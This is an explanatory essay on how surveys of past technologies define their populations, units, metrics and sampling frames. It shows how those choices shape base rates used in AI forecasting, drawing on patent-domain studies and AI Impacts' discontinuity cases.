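# Defining populations of technologies: what counts as one technology, where the cases come from, and how this affects base rates for AI

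## Why surveys of past technologies need a defined population

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on the history of other technologies. A forecaster who wonders whether AI will improve in a sudden jump, or fall short of high expectations, may ask how often earlier technologies did either and use the answer as a starting estimate. Such an estimate is called a base rate, which is the share of a population that has some property. Beck illustrates this in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus. If 5 percent of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random from it has a 5 percent chance of having red hair. Base rates are harder to find for technologies because nobody keeps a census of them. Someone has to compile a list, decide what belongs on it, and count.

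Much public argument about AI relies on remembered cases rather than counts, but one case cannot show how often anything happens. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, draws from history the lesson that technology makes lives better. Drimmer (2025), a historian of the book, objects in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* to the slogan in that title, which promoters of AI repeat as a promise that their own product will lift humanity in the same way. Nuclear weapons are the darker precedent, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that take lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Many of these lessons need only one case. AI researchers can borrow a vocabulary of deterrence from the nuclear era, learn to avoid a policy that failed, or show that governments once took a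 radical proposal seriously. Hatz argues that such uses hold up even where the two technologies differ a good deal.

### Why remembered cases give no frequency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the simplest frequency view of probability, in which the probability of an attribute in a finite class is the number of members with that attribute divided by the total number of members. Remembered cases contribute to the numerator but don't supply the denominator. Someone who recalls that the atomic bomb arrived abruptly can't work out from that case how many other technologies arrived gradually. If the bomb is the only member of the class, the frequency can only be 0 or 1, just as the frequency of heads for a fair coin tossed once can only be 0 or 1. Among the works in Hatz's review, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) acknowledge this "n=1 problem", along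 with possible biases in the historical record.

Collecting more remembered cases does not fix this problem, because people do not recall cases at random. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that people in an uncertain moment turn to history and tend to settle on episodes that ended reassuringly, such as a nuclear arms race that the great powers managed. A pessimist can list disasters just as quickly. Either way, the speaker has picked the cases for their endings, so a tally of them mostly reflects which endings the speaker was looking for.

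Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Political scientists had studied a few fast-growing industrializing countries, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over labor, and many scholars concluded that repressing labor helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, countries with more repression grew faster, and repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In a wider sample that included slow-growing countries, repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation, and countries with more of it tended to grow slightly more slowly.

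A specialist who studies East Asia has not chosen countries by their growth, but growth there averaged 5.2 percent a year, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa. Choosing countries by region therefore biased the sample almost as surely as choosing them by growth would have. Selecting technologies by fame causes the same problem. A writer who lists the twenty best-known inventions has not asked which of them succeeded, but failed inventions rarely become well known, so the list will leave most of them out.

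Geddes argued that the five favorite cases could never have established a link between repression and growth, but did not claim to have refuted the link, which might reappear once other causes are taken into account. The remedy Geddes proposed is to identify the whole universe of cases to which a claim applies and find a way to measure the things the claim mentions. If the universe is too large to examine in full, researchers can draw a random sample from it. Geddes's own universe was the developing countries on which the World Bank collected data, plus Taiwan, minus high-income oil exporters, countries with Communist governments, countries at civil war for more than a third of the period, and countries with under a million people. Because Geddes wrote these exclusions down, readers can dispute them. A survey of technologies has the same advantage over recalling examples from memory, because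 its compiler has to count the dull and failed cases along with the striking ones, by rules that other people can inspect.

### Four choices behind every list

The population of a survey consists of all the technologies it means to speak about, whether or not anyone has listed them. "Every textile machine that anyone sold in nineteenth-century Europe" is a population, although no complete list of those machines exists. To get from a population to a set of cases, a compiler makes four choices:

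- the unit of analysis, which is what the survey counts as one technology;
- the metric, the measured quantity that stands for a technology's progress;
- the sampling frame, the actual list or source from which the compiler draws cases;
- the inclusion rule, the test a candidate must pass to stay in the survey.

Suppose a Belfast linen maker starts selling a pedal-driven flax comb in 1852, and forty mills buy it. By 1880 a steam-powered rival has replaced it and the firm has closed.

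Whether the comb counts as a technology depends on the survey's granularity, meaning how broad or narrow its units are. A compiler who uses broad units may have a single entry for textile machinery, which counts as a great success, so the comb's failure doesn't appear in the results. A compiler who uses narrow units gives the comb its own entry, and may give another to the steam-powered rival.

Whether the combing machine counts as a discontinuity, meaning a jump worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, depends on the metric. Suppose a good worker with hand tools combed 10 kilograms of flax a day in 1830 and 12 kilograms in 1850, a gain of 0.1 kilograms a year, and the machine raised the figure to 20 kilograms in 1852. The extra 8 kilograms equal eighty years of progress at the old rate but arrived in two, so the machine was seventy-eight years ahead of the trend and counts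 as a discontinuity. But suppose the machine was also expensive, and the cost of combing a kilogram of flax kept falling at the same pace as in the previous twenty years. Measured by cost, there was no discontinuity. If the mills threw away their daily output records, cost may be the only metric left, or there may be none, in which case the machine is left out of the survey for lack of data.

The sampling frame can exclude the comb before anyone looks for data. A patent register will contain it if the maker applied for a patent. An encyclopedia of inventions whose editors chose the entries a century later probably won't include it. A compiler who asks friends for examples will hear about the comb only if one of them knows the Belfast linen trade.

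Even if the comb gets through all of this, the compiler may still require thirty years of continuous use, which is sensible because short histories make trends unreliable. The comb lasted only twenty-eight years, so a rule that looks purely technical would exclude it for failing too soon.

Hatz's review has both a frame and an inclusion rule, though it samples papers rather than technologies. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work, followed up reference lists, and then discarded works that made no explicit recommendation about AI governance or risk. The frame would exclude a paper in Japanese, while the inclusion rule would exclude an English paper that the search had found if it covered nuclear history well but made no such recommendation.

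### Survivorship bias and documentation bias

Missing cases distort a frequency when technologies with the property in question are more or less likely to be missing than the rest. Losing cases evenly does little harm, since a compiler who lost every second card from a file of technologies would still have roughly the same proportions.

Survivorship bias is the distortion that arises when failures drop out of a list before anyone counts it. If manufacturers put 100 new farm machines on sale, 30 succeed and 70 fail, and a museum later acquires 24 of the successes and 6 of the failures, a visitor who counts every machine in the museum will find a success rate of 80 percent, when the true rate was 30 percent. Even a list that includes every survivor can have this bias. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, make this argument about datasets that contain every country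 in the world. Researchers who use these datasets have not deliberately selected cases, but some political units did not last long enough to be included, and the factor under study may have affected which ones lasted. A catalogue of every technology now in use would be biased in the same way.

Documentation bias arises because some technologies leave more and better records than others, and it can occur even when no technology has failed. A navy tests its guns every few years and files the results, while village weavers improve their looms over the same decades and write nothing down. Both technologies survive and progress, but a researcher can plot a trend only for the guns. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which reports an experiment with a language model meant to reflect the world of 1930, describes the general mechanism: people had unequal means to write, publish and preserve texts,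 so the surviving record over-represents literate and well-connected groups. The imbalance can grow later, because archives keep only part of what people wrote and digitizers scan only part of what archives keep.

Neither bias has a size or direction until the compiler has defined a population. A list of twelve well-documented naval guns may include every heavy gun in one navy, but be a lopsided sample of weapons and a nearly useless sample of technology in general. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, finds that disputes over whether a study is biased often stall over which frame of comparison is appropriate. A critic who calls a list of technologies skewed and a compiler who denies it may have different populations in mind.

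### One case, many classes

Even if every survey were perfect, a forecaster would still have to decide which one applies. A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new case, as when a doctor compares a patient with earlier patients of the same age. Every case belongs to many such sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man's chance of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker and a professor of philosophy, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs between these groups. If probabilities are only frequencies within groups, he has one probability as a male and another as a non-smoker, but no single probability of his own. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn stated it in 1876, in a passage that Beck quotes, by noting that a thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many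 classes.

Different reference classes sometimes give similar estimates. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a course on forecasting, estimates the chance, as of November 2021, that Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, or 84 percent. Excluding terms that ended earlier than the point Biden had already reached gives 49 of 53, or 92 percent. Mortality tables for a man of 78 give about 85 percent. In other cases the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of class. Beck looks back at how likely a year of inflation above 5 percent in the United States would have seemed early in the Covid pandemic. Such years made up 15 of the previous 73 and none of the previous 30, so the base rate was either about 20 percent or zero, depending on the period used.

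AI looks more like the inflation case. Makrehchi (2025) classes it with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and with the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone as the next step in computing. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) classes it with electricity and the internet. Tooze denies that the current race to build AI repeats the Manhattan Project, because speculative finance drives the AI race but did not drive the Manhattan Project. These classes may have different rates of sudden jumps and of disappointed hopes.

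Venn offered two pieces of advice that conflict, because a narrower class resembles the new case more closely but soon contains too few members to count. Narrowing also lets a forecaster cheat, knowingly or not. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3 percent chance of winning the 2016 election. Its writer had put Trump in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president", and then observed that no member had won. The chapter recommends simple classes defined by obvious and objective features, or an average over many classes so that no single choice dominates.

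Even with better-defined classes, a count of past cases does not directly give a forecast. If 5 percent of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random from it has a 5 percent chance of having red hair. Beck contrasts this with a North Korean missile test. If tests had taken place in 5 percent of past years, 5 percent would be a reasonable starting estimate for next year, but whether a test happens depends on political decisions rather than a random draw. AI was not drawn at random from the population of technologies either, so a historical base rate is a starting estimate that other evidence about AI can change, perhaps by a lot.

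### Whether it happens and how often

People study the history of technology to learn whether something has ever happened, such as a technology making a century's worth of progress all at once, or to learn how often it happens. These two questions require different samples.

To find out whether technologies ever jump, a researcher should look where jumps are most likely. One well-documented jump is enough to refute the claim that technologies never jump, even if the researcher went looking for it. A random sample works poorly here because it can easily miss rare cases. If one technology in fifty has ever made such a jump, a random draw of fifty technologies from a large population has a 36 percent chance of containing none. A targeted search also turns up the detailed cases that show how jumps happen.

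Researchers can't estimate how often technologies jump from cases that people nominated because they had jumped. Twenty such cases will show a rate near 100 percent, whatever the rate in the population. To estimate the rate, researchers need a stated population and either a full count of it or a fairly large random sample. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn against choosing a very small sample entirely at random. For example, if 20 percent of technologies jump, a random sample of five has a one-in-three chance of containing no jumps, and about a one-in-four chance of containing two or more, which would suggest a rate of at least 40 percent.

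Only an account of how the cases were chosen distinguishes the two kinds of list. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, for example, explains that the project set out mainly to learn how easily large jumps can be found, and that its cases are probably heavily biased toward them. Other writers may still use such a list as if it were a sample of all technologies. A reader of the online essay *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to its conclusions about AI because its historical cases came largely from the AI Impacts collection and left out important technologies that had developed without a jump.

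## What counts as one technology

Anyone compiling a list of technologies has to decide whether electronics is one technology or whether the radio, the transistor and the circuit board each get an entry. The ordinary meaning of "technology" does not settle this, and technologies have no equivalent of the existing political borders that let Geddes count developing countries.

In *The structure of invention*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2007) defines a technology as a means to fulfill a human purpose, which may be a device such as a diesel engine, an industrial process such as filtration, or an algorithm that recognizes speech. He also accepts two wider meanings. One is a body of practices and components, such as electronics. The other is the whole collection of means by which a people supplies itself with material goods, which is roughly what people mean when they complain that technology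 has sped up life.

The meaning of "technology" that a compiler chooses affects which questions make sense. In a passage from a 2009 book, reproduced on the quotation page *W. Brian Arthur*, Arthur observes that the three kinds of technology begin and develop differently. The steam engine began as a new concept and developed as engineers changed its internal parts. Electronics formed around certain phenomena and components, and develops as its parts and practices change. A sudden improvement in the steam engine is fairly easy to define, but defining one in electronics requires first choosing which parts to track. In the widest sense there is only one technology, so no frequency can be calculated across technologies.

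Counting technologies is difficult even under the first meaning, because technologies consist of other technologies. Arthur's example is the jet engine, which contains an air intake, a compressor, a combustion system, a turbine and an exhaust. The compressor is also a technology by Arthur's definition, since it is a means to a purpose, compressing the incoming air. It depends in turn on one mechanism that sets the angle of its vanes and another that controls pressure surges. Arthur calls this property recursiveness and finds that the layers can go five or six deep. They also continue upward, from the engine to the airliner to air transport. The definition doesn't specify which layer to count.

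### Technological domains

Researchers have mostly worked at the two ends of this scale. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) describes historians who study single inventions, such as the transistor, and economists who treat all technology as one quantity that raises output. Lists of single inventions take experts a lot of work to compile, and they tend to exaggerate the importance of individual inventions when progress came through a long series of them. Treating technology as one quantity lets economists measure its effects but doesn't explain what produces them.

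Christopher Magee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a unit between the two, the technological domain. Artifacts belong to the same domain if they perform the same generic function and draw on the same recognizable body of knowledge. Batteries, capacitors and flywheels all store energy, but engineers need different knowledge to build each, so they form three domains. The group measured long-run improvement in 28 domains. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists the annual rates, which range from 3.1 percent for electric motors to 65.1 percent for optical transmission of information.

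The group also wanted to know which patents belonged to each domain. At first its members read through thousands of patents, but, as MIT News reported, two people could choose entirely different sets for the same technology. Magee and Christopher Benson therefore developed the classification overlap method, which uses the fact that US patents carried codes from two classification systems, one American and one international. *Testing the science/technology relationship by analysis of patent citations of scientific papers* (2017) applies it to 44 domains in three steps:

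1. Search US patents since 1976 for keywords that describe the technology.
2. Rank the US and international classes by how well they represent it.
3. Keep the patents that belong to both the top US class and the top international class.

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, represent milling machines by the patents in both US class 409 and international class B23C. Other researchers can repeat the procedure and get the same set, although it will include some patents that don't belong. In Barry and colleagues' table, the relevancy of the sets ranges from 67 percent for electrical transmission of information to 97 percent for electronic computation.

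Units with repeatable boundaries can still differ in breadth. The same table shows 154 patents for flywheels and 149,491 for integrated circuit processors. *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (2016) treats batteries as a domain and each type of battery as a sub-domain. Barry and colleagues describe hybrid corn as a sub-domain of food production, yet Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, list it as a domain alongside all of electronic computation. The difficulty comes from the word "generic", because someone still has to decide whether the function is producing food or producing corn.

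Singh and colleagues tried to remove this discretion by dividing up the entire US patent system. They started from the patent classes rather than from a particular technology, and paired each of 438 US classes with each of 648 international ones, which gave 283,824 pairs. They discarded pairs whose classes shared fewer patents than would be expected by chance. Image projectors and electrical switchboards, for example, shared 2 patents, when 9.4 would be expected by chance. Finally, they assigned each remaining patent to a single pair and kept the pairs with at least 100 patents, which left 1,757 domains.

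They chose the minimum of 100 partly for efficiency and partly because it seemed a reasonable size for a coherent technology. Their counts of domains by size show how much depends on it:

| Smallest domain counted | Number of domains | Share of all patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patent | 13,142 | 99.5% |
| 10 patents | 4,742 | 99.0% |
| 100 patents | 1,757 | 97.2% |
| 1,000 patents | 604 | 89.5% |

A compiler could therefore report 13,142 technologies or 604 from the same records, and the choice can change a base rate as well as a total. Singh and colleagues used patterns of patent citation to estimate how fast each domain improves. Of the 1,757 domains, 201 (11 percent) improve faster than 36.5 percent a year, their figure for integrated circuits. Among the 50 largest domains, 19 (38 percent) do. Across the full list, size explains about 2 percent of the variation in speed, but the largest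 domains include many in software and telecommunications. In the full list, hammocks and other camping equipment, with 115 patents, count as much as semiconductor devices, with 233,828.

### Patent classes as ready-made units

Someone compiling a list of technologies could avoid these calculations by counting each patent class as one technology. Patent offices have already sorted millions of inventions into classes, and they weren't trying to support a theory of technological progress. But they sort patents to help examiners find earlier inventions, and they have repeatedly changed how they do it. Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, traced these changes back to the early nineteenth century.

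Some boundaries between patent classes were drawn to divide work among examiners. When the number of US classes rose from 22 to 36 in 1868, the Commissioner of Patents explained that certain subjects had attracted so many inventors that the office had to split them to share the work. Nineteenth-century officials also sorted inventions by the industry that used them, so a device for cooling beer and a device for cooling milk went into different classes. Later officials sorted by function and would put both under heat exchange. Sorting by function also produces odd groupings, such as a subclass for dispensing liquids that contains both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. Because the office never revised everything at once, classes for bee culture and butchering remained alongside the functional ones.

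When the office creates, merges or abolishes a class, it also reclassifies old patents to fit. By 2015, 40 percent of the patents it had granted in 1976 had moved to a different main class. The class for artificial intelligence dates from 1998, but it contains a 1963 patent for an "adaptive neuron" that examiners had originally filed under electrical communications. Most of the older patents moved into the AI class came from two computing classes that no longer exist. A researcher using the 2015 classes would therefore find an AI patent from 1963, when the office had no AI class.

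Lafond and Kim show that whether new fields of technology seem to be becoming rarer can depend on which version of the patent classification a researcher uses. According to old records of the classification, the patent office added about two and a half classes a year, at a fairly steady pace. If a researcher instead dates each of today's classes by its first patent, most of them appear in the nineteenth century and new ones become steadily rarer.

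Lafond and Kim compared patents granted in the same year and originally filed in the same class, and found that those the patent office later reclassified had generally received more citations. Class boundaries therefore seem to shift most around influential inventions, which are often the most important ones for a survey to count correctly. Lafond and Kim conclude that a patent class can hardly serve as a technological domain with a stable definition. Singh and colleagues used the current classes, and acknowledge that the classes in force when each patent was granted would have produced a slightly different set of domains. Anyone who counts patent classes should therefore give the date of the classification along with the number.

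### How granularity changes a base rate

The effect of broad units on a base rate can be worked out with a short formula. Let q be the chance that a narrow technology shows some event during its history, such as a large discontinuity. The chance that it does not is 1 − q. If a compiler groups k narrow technologies under one heading, and what happens to one has no bearing on the others, the chance that none of them shows the event is (1 − q) multiplied by itself k times. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

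1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose each narrow technology has a 2 percent chance of having had a large jump, independent of the others. A survey that counts each one separately will find a jump in about 2 percent of its entries. If the survey groups them in tens, the figure rises to 18 percent, and in twenties, to 33 percent. From the same events, one author could write that large jumps are very rare and another that a third of technologies have had one. A base rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what was counted as one technology.

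Readers can use the formula to work out the rate for narrow technologies from the rate for broad headings, but only if they know roughly how many technologies each heading covers. A rate of 33 percent for headings implies a rate of 2 percent for narrow technologies if each heading covers twenty of them, and about 8 percent if each covers five. Lists that mix broad and narrow entries are harder to interpret, and a sample drawn from Wikipedia has already led to a dispute over this. If half the entries in a list were single technologies and half were groups of twenty, the overall rate would be about 18 percent, which is far from both the 2 percent rate for single technologies and the 33 percent rate for groups.

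A group's chance of a jump also depends on whether its technologies jump independently. The chance would be 2 percent, the same as for any single technology, if all twenty always jumped together, and 40 percent if at most one in each group ever jumped. Real groups probably fall between these extremes, and often below the 33 percent that independence gives, because related technologies share parts and knowledge. For example, an advance in photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, can improve both processors and memory chips at once.

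The formula also assumes that an event in any member counts as an event for the whole group. This is true if a compiler marks "robotics" as discontinuous because one type of robot improved suddenly, but not if the compiler plots a single average for the field. If one of twenty equally important parts doubles in performance and the others stay the same, the average rises by 5 percent, and the jump may not stand out from the ordinary trend.

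Defining technologies more broadly makes them look less prone to failure, because people seldom say that a broad field has failed while any part of it survives. If half of all narrow technologies fail, independently of one another, all ten technologies in a group will fail only about once in a thousand cases. Broader definitions also make technologies look more prone to jumps. A forecaster who takes a rate of jumps from a survey of broad fields and a rate of failure from a survey of individual products is therefore combining rates for different kinds of unit.

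### Successors and duplicates

Compilers also group technologies across time when they treat a new device as a continuation of an old one. Arthur's test for this uses a technology's base principle, which is the idea of using some effect for a purpose, as a clock uses the regular beat of a pendulum or a quartz crystal. A radically new technology achieves its purpose through a base principle that nobody had used for that purpose before. By this test the turbojet was new, because it pushed aircraft forward with a jet of gas, while earlier engines used pistons to turn a propeller. James Watt's steam engine was an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's, because Watt added a separate condenser but kept the principle. Arthur notes that an improvement can matter more to the economy than an invention, and that whether a principle is new is often debatable. The turboprop, in which a gas turbine turns a propeller,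 is hard to classify by this test.

Triulzi and Magee, by contrast, have a single series for passenger aircraft from 1926 to 1975, which covers the change from propeller airliners to jets. The two treatments are compatible because they concern different layers. Arthur compares engines, whose purpose is to power an aircraft, while the series follows aircraft, whose purpose is to carry passengers. At the aircraft layer, a jet engine is a new component in an existing technology, much as the condenser was in the steam engine. A compiler can therefore reasonably count jet and propeller aircraft as one item or two, provided they say which layer the list describes and stay with it. Triulzi and Magee do give some successors their own series, separating light-emitting diodes from incandescent lamps and optical communications from electrical ones.

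Other researchers have divided technologies differently. *Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019) reviews several ways of measuring technical change. Koh and Magee followed broad functions, such as storing or transporting information, and found continuous progress whichever devices dominated at the time. They treated telegraph cables and optical fibers as part of the same history. Fisher and Pry treated technical change as the replacement of one method by another, as when coal replaced wood, so they had to count the old and new methods separately.

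How a compiler divides technologies can create or remove a discontinuity. Suppose the best lamp of one type improves steadily from 10 to 15 units of brightness over fifty years, a gain of 0.1 units a year. The next year a company introduces a lamp based on a different principle that gives 30 units, and it improves smoothly from then on. A compiler who treats lighting as one technology will record a jump equal to about 150 years of progress at the earlier rate, while one who gives each type of lamp its own entry will record two smooth trends and no jump, because the increase from 15 to 30 occurs between entries. The decision also affects which failures are recorded. The failure of the Belfast flax comb appears only if its steam-powered rival has a separate entry.

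Whether successive devices that serve the same function should count as one technology or several depends on the question. A compiler studying how suddenly people can gain a capability should count them as one, because users experience the combined improvement. Measuring how often promising inventions disappear requires separate entries, since a single entry would hide the failure of each device that was replaced.

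Duplicates arise when two entries overlap. Benson and Magee found that 1.4 percent of their patents for integrated circuit processors also appeared in their set for solar cells. Singh and colleagues removed such overlaps by assigning each patent to the largest domain that contained it, which mostly removed patents from the smaller domains. Their set for internal combustion engines lost less than 1 percent of its patents, while the set for scanning probes, a microscope technology, fell from 2,946 to 568.

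Duplicates are harder to remove when one technology is part of another. Arthur's *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?* describes the triode, a vacuum tube to which Lee de Forest added a third electrode, hoping to amplify radio signals. The tube did not amplify until engineers combined it with other components in 1911 and 1912. Further combinations made modern radio transmitters possible and, because a triode can also act as a switch, led to early computers. A list with entries for the triode, radio and the electronic computer includes the triode three times, once by itself and twice as a component. If a better triode caused all three to improve suddenly, someone compiling the list would record three discontinuities from one advance.

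There is no mechanical rule for deciding which of these entries to drop. Arthur concedes that which earlier technologies count as the parents of a later one is partly a matter of taste. But a compiler can note which entries contain or replace others and calculate the base rate with and without them. If the two figures are close, the duplicates have little effect on it.

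## Choosing the metric that represents a technology

A compiler who has settled what counts as one technology still has to choose a metric, and most technologies offer several. AI Impacts illustrates this with the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fiber from its seeds. A better gin might improve any of eight metrics:

- cotton ginned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions;
- cotton that users gin per day;
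- cotton that users gin per worker per day;
- the same figure, adjusted for the quality of the cotton and of the worker;
- the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton;
- the number of injuries to workers;
- the number of gins in use;
- the value of cotton.

Eli Whitney invented the best-known cotton gin in 1793. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* measures gins in pounds of cotton per person per day, which writers of the time often reported. The researchers say they would have preferred a metric close to what gin owners wanted, such as the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton, but they had no clear data on that. On the metric they used, Whitney's gin was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend.

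Measuring a cotton gin's output in pounds per person per day doesn't account for the price of the machine, the skill it requires, the animals or water that power it, the injuries it causes or the quality of the fiber. Joseph Eve's gin of 1788 had high output per worker but was expensive and needed wind, water or animals for power. Whitney's gin damaged the fiber but could handle a type of cotton that was easier to grow. The researchers therefore looked for indirect evidence about cost. Most plantations had a gin of the new type within five years, which suggests a big improvement. But some growers kept using older foot-powered gins for at least sixty years, and American cotton production grew about as fast before 1793 as after. The researchers tentatively doubt that Whitney's gin caused a large jump in cost-effectiveness, though it may have caused a moderate one.

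A compiler who tries several metrics for each technology, and counts the technology as discontinuous if any of them jumps, will find more discontinuities than one who tries a single metric. If eight independent metrics each have a 5 percent chance of a jump, the formula for grouped technologies gives a 34 percent chance that at least one jumps. The compiler therefore needs to report the number of metrics tried along with the base rate.

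### One event on several metrics

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technological jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by the weight of TNT that would cause an equal explosion. On this metric, the first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend, or more than 3,000 years ahead under other reasonable ways of drawing the trend.

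The cost of an explosion shows no such jump. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to build per ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. Including development costs, spread over the nine bombs built by 1946, raises the bomb's figure to about $111,000. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive, while the bomb price covers the whole weapon. AI Impacts found too few earlier prices to calculate a trend, but saw no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper.

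Neither metric covers everything an air force cares about. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) suggests that energy per dollar is the better measure if the goal is to blow things up cheaply. But a single plane can carry an atomic bomb, while small bombs with the same total energy need many planes and crews, which cost far more than the bombs. The cost of delivering an explosion to its target may therefore have fallen suddenly even if the cost of the explosive did not.

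The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, laid in 1858, shows how much can depend on a detail of the metric, in this case the length of the message. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses the time needed to send a 140-character message, a length its researchers chose "somewhat arbitrarily". By this measure the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend. But the cable was so slow that a 98-word message from Queen Victoria took 16 hours to transmit, according to Conversable Economist's *When information flows became fast* (2018). At that rate, a 1,400-word text would have taken nine and a half days, and a fast ship would have been quicker for anything longer.

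Even the figure of 1,400 words depends on which message is used to calculate the cable's speed. President James Buchanan's reply had 149 words and took 10 hours, and at that rate the cable would have been faster than the ship for texts up to about 3,400 words. A 2,000-word newspaper report would have arrived four days after the ship at the Queen's rate, but four days before it at Buchanan's.

The telegraph caused no jump in a third metric that engineers often use, the amount of information a link can carry per second multiplied by the distance it covers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no discontinuity in this product between 1840 and 2015. According to a later note on the page, it contains uncorrected errors, but they probably don't affect this conclusion. AI Impacts had expected the narrower metric, which counts only links across the ocean, to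 be more prone to jumps because it excludes some earlier technologies, such as chains of signal towers on land.

### How steady progress can produce a jump

A metric can jump even when the machines it measures improve steadily. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* treats this flight as a discontinuity of 351 years.

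That number reflects how slowly ships had been improving. Ocean liners had gained about 0.22 knots a year since 1841, and the record stood at 26 knots in 1909. At that pace, they would have needed about 361 years to gain another 80 knots. Subtracting the roughly ten years that had passed since the last record leaves 351.

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because planes could finally fly far enough, not because they had suddenly become fast. The Wright brothers' first powered airplane flew at about 26 knots in 1903, and a steady gain of 5 knots a year would have brought aircraft to 106 knots by 1919. But the earliest planes flew only a few hundred feet, and a plane had to fly about 1,600 miles without landing to compete for the record. Sixteen years of progress in speed therefore entered the record at once. If the Wrights' plane had been able to cross the ocean in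 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships, too little to count as a discontinuity.

Airspeed records support this explanation. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) includes a series of them from 1903 to 1976, which shows no discontinuity in 1919. The only discontinuity in the series is a 19-year one in 1956.

Range also explains a jump of about 500 years in the speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic, which came with the Soviet test of an intercontinental missile in 1957. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can travel far only if it reaches a very high speed early in its flight. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic had to be much faster than the airplanes of the time. Someone could have predicted the jump from the steady growth of rocket speeds, but not from the Atlantic record alone.

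New products can cross similar thresholds in a market. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) summarizes Christensen's account of innovations that start in a niche, where buyers' needs differ from those of the mainstream, and improve quickly until they meet mainstream needs too. A metric that covers only the mainstream market would miss the early improvement and could show a jump when the product enters that market.

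Metrics with a minimum requirement may therefore be unusually prone to jumps. AI Impacts tracked the speed of passengers, messages and weapons across the Atlantic. These 3 of its 38 metrics supplied 16 of its 88 discontinuities. Some events are counted more than once among the 16. The 1919 flight counts twice, because the plane could have carried either a passenger or a bomb. Columbus's second voyage counts three times, each time as a jump of 1,465 years, although the jump probably occurred mainly because his first voyage had been slow.

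### Which kinds of metric jump most

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they measure. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is a desirable characteristic that is not close to the technology's whole purpose. A performance proxy, such as cotton ginned per person per day, is closer to that purpose. A value proxy, such as the real price of books, also accounts for costs. AI Impacts separately distinguished products that people use from technical quantities, such as the intensity of light.

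| Kind of metric | Number of metrics | Discontinuities | Average per metric | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 81% |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 33% |
| All other kinds | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 13% |

The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. The gap comes partly from counting similar metrics separately. Four of the product features are versions of the height of the tallest structure, such as the tallest ever built and the tallest still standing. Each of the four had between five and eight discontinuities, and three of them include one caused by the Eiffel Tower. Another product feature, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships, had eleven discontinuities, but they disappear if the trend is drawn as a hyperbola, a curve that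 steepens faster than an exponential one.

Counting each metric only once, however many times it jumped, reduces the effect of repeated jumps. By that count, 13 of the 16 product features jumped, compared with 7 of the other 22 metrics. The difference is still large, but the researchers chose most of the cases because they expected to find jumps, and they may have done so more often for features than for other metrics.

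Grace suggests an explanation. If people care a lot about a measure, they search hard for ways to improve it and usually find many small ones. They put less effort into features, so a single ambitious project can change a feature a lot. Transatlantic travel weakly supports this explanation. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service, and the record rose in small steps from 1841 to 1909. Aviators later showed less interest in the Atlantic record, which then rose in bigger steps.

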